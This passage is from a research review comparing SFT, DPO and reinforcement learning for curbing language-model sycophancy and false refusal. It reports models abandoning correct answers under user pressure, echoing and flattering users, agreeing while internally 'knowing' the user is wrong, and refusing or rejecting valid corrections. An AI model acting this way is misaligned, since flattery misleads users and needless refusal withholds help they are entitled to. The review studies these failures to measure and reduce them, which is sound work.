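One feature the successful pairs share is that the chosen and rejected replies differ in the behaviour that needs to change. When Razin and colleagues trained mostly on pairs of refusals, their models refused less. In the Hausa study, many of the machine-translated pairs compared two safe answers, and adding the translated pairs left the false refusal rate after DPO unchanged at 11%.

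Another feature is that the pairs correct mistakes in both directions, on prompts that look alike. Maniyar and colleagues' legal pairs do this almost perfectly, because the question and both replies stay the same and only the document changes. The polarization pairs also corrected both kinds of mistake, but on different posts and in unequal numbers, and they mainly moved the threshold.

The answers in the preference pairs also have to be in a form that suits the model. A polarization model trained to write rationales improved after DPO on pairs containing rationales, with macro-F1 rising from 0.771 to 0.789. A version trained to give only the label fell from 0.781 to 0.699 after the same kind of training. Li and colleagues' better results with self-generated refusals are consistent with this.

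Reinforcement learning can build the same balance into its reward. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" on an answerable question lost 1 point. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 if the model also explained correctly what was missing. A model that always abstained would therefore average at most −0.4 points per question, while one that always answered would average at least 0. Liang and colleagues report that the trained model abstained much better on unanswerable questions than the model they started from and still did well on answerable ones.

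## Which method keeps the judgment of when to agree with a user?

SFT and DPO can both stop a model from giving in to a mistaken user, but both often do it by making the model harder to correct. When researchers used the two methods to train models on the same answers, this side effect was about equally common under each. Training a model to resist pressure and accept evidence at the same time helps with either method, though not in every model. It is harder to tell where excessive agreement comes from, because a preference stage can raise or lower it depending on which models wrote the preference pairs.

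### Why resistance alone is a poor test

A model with good judgment keeps its answer when a user wrongly disputes it and changes it when the user is right, but many studies test only the first case. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, trained models on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer, then measured how often the models picked an answer the user suggested. A model that ignored every user suggestion would do very well on such a test.

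*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often two of Anthropic's models adopt a suggested position. When the user made the suggestion, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when a source described as reliable made the same suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so much of Opus 5's resistance was a mistake.

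A two-sided test counts how often a model accepts right corrections (hits) and wrong ones (false alarms). Lower discrimination (d′) means the model is worse at telling the two apart, and a higher threshold (c) means it accepts corrections of either kind less readily.

### Stubbornness after imitation

In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image-and-text models on conversations in which the user's remark was always misleading and the example answer was always truthful. They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about other images and added a tentative opinion from the user. The table shows how often the models changed a wrong answer to match a right opinion, and how often they changed a right answer to match a wrong one. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

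| Model | Accepts a right correction | Accepts a wrong one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 34.4% | 13.0% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| After SFT | 6.2% | 0.55% | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| After reflective tuning | 28.9% | 3.5% | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 41.7% | 19.3% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| After SFT | 2.2% | 0.55% | 0.52 | 2.28 |
| After reflective tuning | 25.2% | 6.6% | 0.84 | 1.09 |

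SFT nearly eliminated wrongful agreement, but it also eliminated most rightful correction. This is close to a pure threshold shift, since d′ changes only slightly, and in opposite directions in the two models, while c rises by more than a point in both. One-sided data would produce this pattern because "never change your answer" fits every example.

A single overall score would have hidden the damage, because a model that is usually right gains from never changing its answer. When Pi and colleagues added up Qwen's scores over all seven versions of the test, the total rose slightly after SFT. More data of the same kind helped only a little, raising the share of right corrections Qwen accepted from 2.6% after training on 8,000 examples to 6.2% after 30,000.

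Reflective tuning, the method that Pi and colleagues propose, is also SFT. Its examples include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and each example answer describes the image and reasons about whether the user's remark is misleading before giving a conclusion. The tuned models kept well over half of their willingness to accept right corrections. The reasoning seems to matter more than the balance of the data. When the researchers removed the reasoning step and kept the description and conclusion, Qwen accepted only 10.2% of right corrections. Prompting the untrained model to work through the steps instead made it more willing to agree, and it accepted 60.0% of right corrections and 35.1% of wrong ones. Reasoning also made answers take more than three times as long.

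*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) provides similar evidence from text models. In one test, an unsure user offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that each model had got wrong. Models trained simply to distrust users rejected true information, while those trained with a method that rewarded careful reasoning accepted between 65% and 80% of these corrections.

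### The same answers under both losses

Pi and colleagues didn't test DPO. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both imitation fine-tuning and DPO with the same prompts, chosen answers, learning rate and number of training passes, so it is the fairest comparison of how the two methods affect agreement with users.

Their test has two turns. The model answers a question, and then the user replies with either pressure or evidence. Pressure is a bare challenge of the form "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X is wrong. Evidence is a reference note that supports the right answer. Two rates follow:

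$$R_{\mathrm{UY}}=\frac{\text{right answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{all answers that were right at first}},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RU}}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{all answers that were wrong at first}}.$$

The rate of unsupported yielding should be low, and the rate of rational updating should be high. Ma and colleagues measured updating twice, once with the note presented neutrally and once with the same text presented as the user's own claim.

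The experiments used four chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B) and four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA asks about obscure people and things, EX-FEVER asks whether a claim is true or false, and AQuA contains math word problems. Before training, the Llama models gave up more than 70% of their right answers under pressure, while Qwen3 gave up only 17%. All four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers after a neutral note, and fewer when the user presented the note's content as their own. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1 gave up right answers under pressure more often (91%) than it corrected wrong ones when given evidence (80%).

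For each model, Ma and colleagues built one set of preference pairs that favoured keeping a right answer under pressure and another that favoured updating on evidence. The sets ranged from 233 to 1,006 pairs. They trained on each set alone and on both together, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on only the chosen answers. The table counts results over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. A result is "clean" if training on a single set achieved its aim without making the other behaviour worse, or if training on the combined set improved all three measures.

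| Trained to | DPO: reached its aim | DPO: clean | SFT: reached its aim | SFT: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | 12 | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| Accept evidence | 13 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Do both | 10 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

Neither DPO nor SFT preserved the behaviour that the training data left out. DPO's side effects were sometimes larger because it changed the models more. On EX-FEVER, when Llama-3.1 was trained only to resist pressure, DPO lowered yielding by 32.9 points and updating after a neutral note by 53.7 points, while SFT lowered them by 10.5 and 9.5 points.

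Combining the two sets helped a great deal. In the same model and dataset, DPO on both sets still lowered yielding by 26.4 points, and it raised updating by 0.9 points. Across all 16 combinations, clean results were two to three times as common as after training only to resist. Ma and colleagues rightly stress that the conflict persists under joint training, but their results also support balanced pairs as a partial remedy.

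The two losses did about equally well on the combined set, but their results differed by model. Averaged over the four datasets, DPO lowered Llama-3.1's yielding by 21 points and SFT by 14, and DPO also improved updating more. In Qwen3, DPO raised yielding by 8 points, while SFT lowered it by 1. Qwen3 yielded more on all four datasets even when DPO trained it only to resist. Ma and colleagues don't explain this increase. Likelihood displacement could be the cause, but they don't report the answer probabilities needed to test this.

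These counts make the evidence look more precise than it is. Any drop, however small, counts as harm, and the TruthfulQA test has only 120 questions. Each rate is based on about half of them, so a single changed answer can turn a clean result into a conflict.

### Shared machinery

The conflict also appeared without any training. Activation steering pushes a model's behaviour one way by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity while it answers. Ma and colleagues computed one direction for yielding and another for updating, then tried 36 combinations of model, location and goal on TruthfulQA. Only five improved updating under both framings without increasing yielding. When they removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, the number rose to ten, although most of these improvements amounted to a few questions.

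The two directions were positively aligned in every model and dataset, with an average cosine between 0.40 and 0.84. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. Such overlap would help a change in one behaviour spread to the other, but some overlap is unavoidable because both behaviours end with the model changing its answer.

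A model can tell a false claim from a true one despite the overlap. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO to cut sycophancy by 46% in one model and 93% in another, while an internal signal that the user was wrong remained.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments with balanced pairs, pressure was always a short challenge and evidence was always an informative note that supported the right answer. A model could therefore satisfy both sets of pairs by trusting any informative note, including a false one. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues more generally that pairs for resisting and updating don't by themselves teach a model whom to trust. It adds a third kind of case, in which a source described as unreliable offers a new answer that the model should reject.

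### Does the preference stage create the problem?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and the preference models trained on their choices sometimes favour a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theory of how optimizing for such preferences can make a model more agreeable and less truthful.

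Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released the model after each training stage. They measured how often the models gave up a right answer after a rebuttal, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered or indulged users who asked for advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

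The ratio slightly overstates SFT's share, because a model that ignored the user's views would score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so SFT accounts for 83% of the excess over 50%, compared with 92% when using the ratio of the raw scores.

Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. SFT and preference answers scored about the same on average, but the SFT stages used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT.

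This comparison is less informative about DPO than about SFT. Under DPO, a high average score in both the chosen and rejected answers largely cancels out. In all three models the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, which would push a model towards sycophancy even if the averages were low. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that preference-trained models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, so SFT may be passing on a fault from another model's preference training.

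### How the authors of the pairs change the result

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. They tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, using 11 challenges such as "Are you sure?" that don't propose another answer. OLMo 3 gave up 12.5% of its right answers after SFT and 31.6% after DPO.

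About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from one recipe, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Under these challenges, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on this half alone, it gave in 38.1% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the log of the ratio between the paired models' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

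The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user making a factual correction, and none of those rewarded false agreement. When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. A slight difference in manner between the writers of the two answers, repeated in the same direction over many thousands of pairs, could explain the sycophancy. Training on 10,000 of these pairs raised the rate only to 14.3%, compared with 33.0% for 100,000, so a developer who repairs a model with a few thousand pairs would probably see little of this effect.

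Both studies tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so directly comparing their results at the SFT and DPO stages shows how far they disagree. All figures are percentages, and higher ones mean more sycophancy.

| Test | OLMo 3: SFT, DPO | Tülu 3: SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: challenge without another answer | 12.5, 31.6 | 11.4, 7.0 |
| Blank and colleagues: user names a wrong answer | 97.5, 96.7 | 71.4, 61.2 |
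| Yang and colleagues: rebuttals on mathematics and medicine | 60.5, 63.8 | 50.9, 45.1 |
| Yang and colleagues: opinions | 79.6, 81.8 | 84.8, 92.0 |
| Yang and colleagues: advice | 83.9, 87.9 | 74.5, 73.7 |

On factual questions, the two studies mostly agree on the direction of DPO's effect. DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic in both studies, except where it was already near the maximum, and made Tülu 3 less so. The size of the change in OLMo 3 depends on what the user says. When the user named a wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in almost every time, so DPO had little room to make it worse. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that went beyond bare doubt, adding arguments and citations at the later steps, which may explain why they saw a small rise where Blank and colleagues saw a large one.

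Yang and colleagues are right that SFT models can be highly sycophantic before any preference training. But Blank and colleagues show that a preference stage can still add a new weakness, in this case giving in to a challenge that offers no alternative. OLMo 3 seems to have acquired the first fault during SFT and the second during preference training.

### Comfort in place of help

DPO improved a different kind of judgment that SFT had left unchanged. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied replies that offer comfort instead of the practical help a user asked for. For instance, a frightened person with diabetes and no insurance needs to know where to get affordable insulin. Raters ignore the supportive sentences in a reply and judge whether the rest answers the request.

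OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family, failed 52.3% of 65 such cases both before post-training and after SFT, but only 13.8% after DPO. The benchmark also includes 35 users who want only sympathy, so giving them unrequested advice counts as a failure. The failure rate for these users rose from 31.4% after SFT to 34.3% after DPO, a difference of one case. If DPO had only shifted the model's threshold towards practical advice, this rate should have risen much more. With practical help as the response to detect, d′ rose from about 0.4 after SFT to about 1.5 after DPO, which suggests that the model got better at telling the two kinds of user apart.

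Part of the gain probably came from better basic conversational ability. On plain questions with no distress or obstacle, the SFT model failed 13.8% of the time and the DPO model never failed. Ariel and Laban attribute the SFT failures to incoherent or non-conversational replies. Two AI judges produced the main scores, though the researchers' own scores on a small sample also improved only at the DPO stage.

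This failure is also distinct from sycophancy. In a separate test with eight models, human raters found 28 of 80 replies sycophantic and 6 lacking in practical help, but only 3 were both. A model can flatter someone's plan and still explain what is wrong with it. So the improvement in OLMo-2 is not evidence that DPO made it better at resisting mistaken users.

The comparison also doesn't show that the DPO loss was responsible for the improvement. The DPO model was trained further on top of SFT, with different training answers as well as a different loss, and any of these changes could have produced the improvement. The same problem affects the stage comparisons by Yang and colleagues, and it can also affect direct comparisons of methods. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, the DPO runs used fresh answers from the model being trained, while one SFT run used old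 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Blank and colleagues separated the effects of the loss and the data by changing one at a time. When they kept the DPO loss and Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the original answers with those of the two Qwen models, the rate of giving in rose from 7.0% to 27.0%. When they kept OLMo 3's chosen answers and changed the loss, the rate was 21.3% with SFT and 31.6% with DPO, even though SFT ran at five times the learning rate. Both the loss and the data matter, but changing which models wrote the answers made about twice as much difference as changing the loss.

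Their measure counts only right answers that a model abandons, so a low rate could also come from a model that rejects every correction. The model trained with swapped labels almost never gave in, but its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its replies named no option. Blank and colleagues didn't test whether it would accept a correction when it was wrong.
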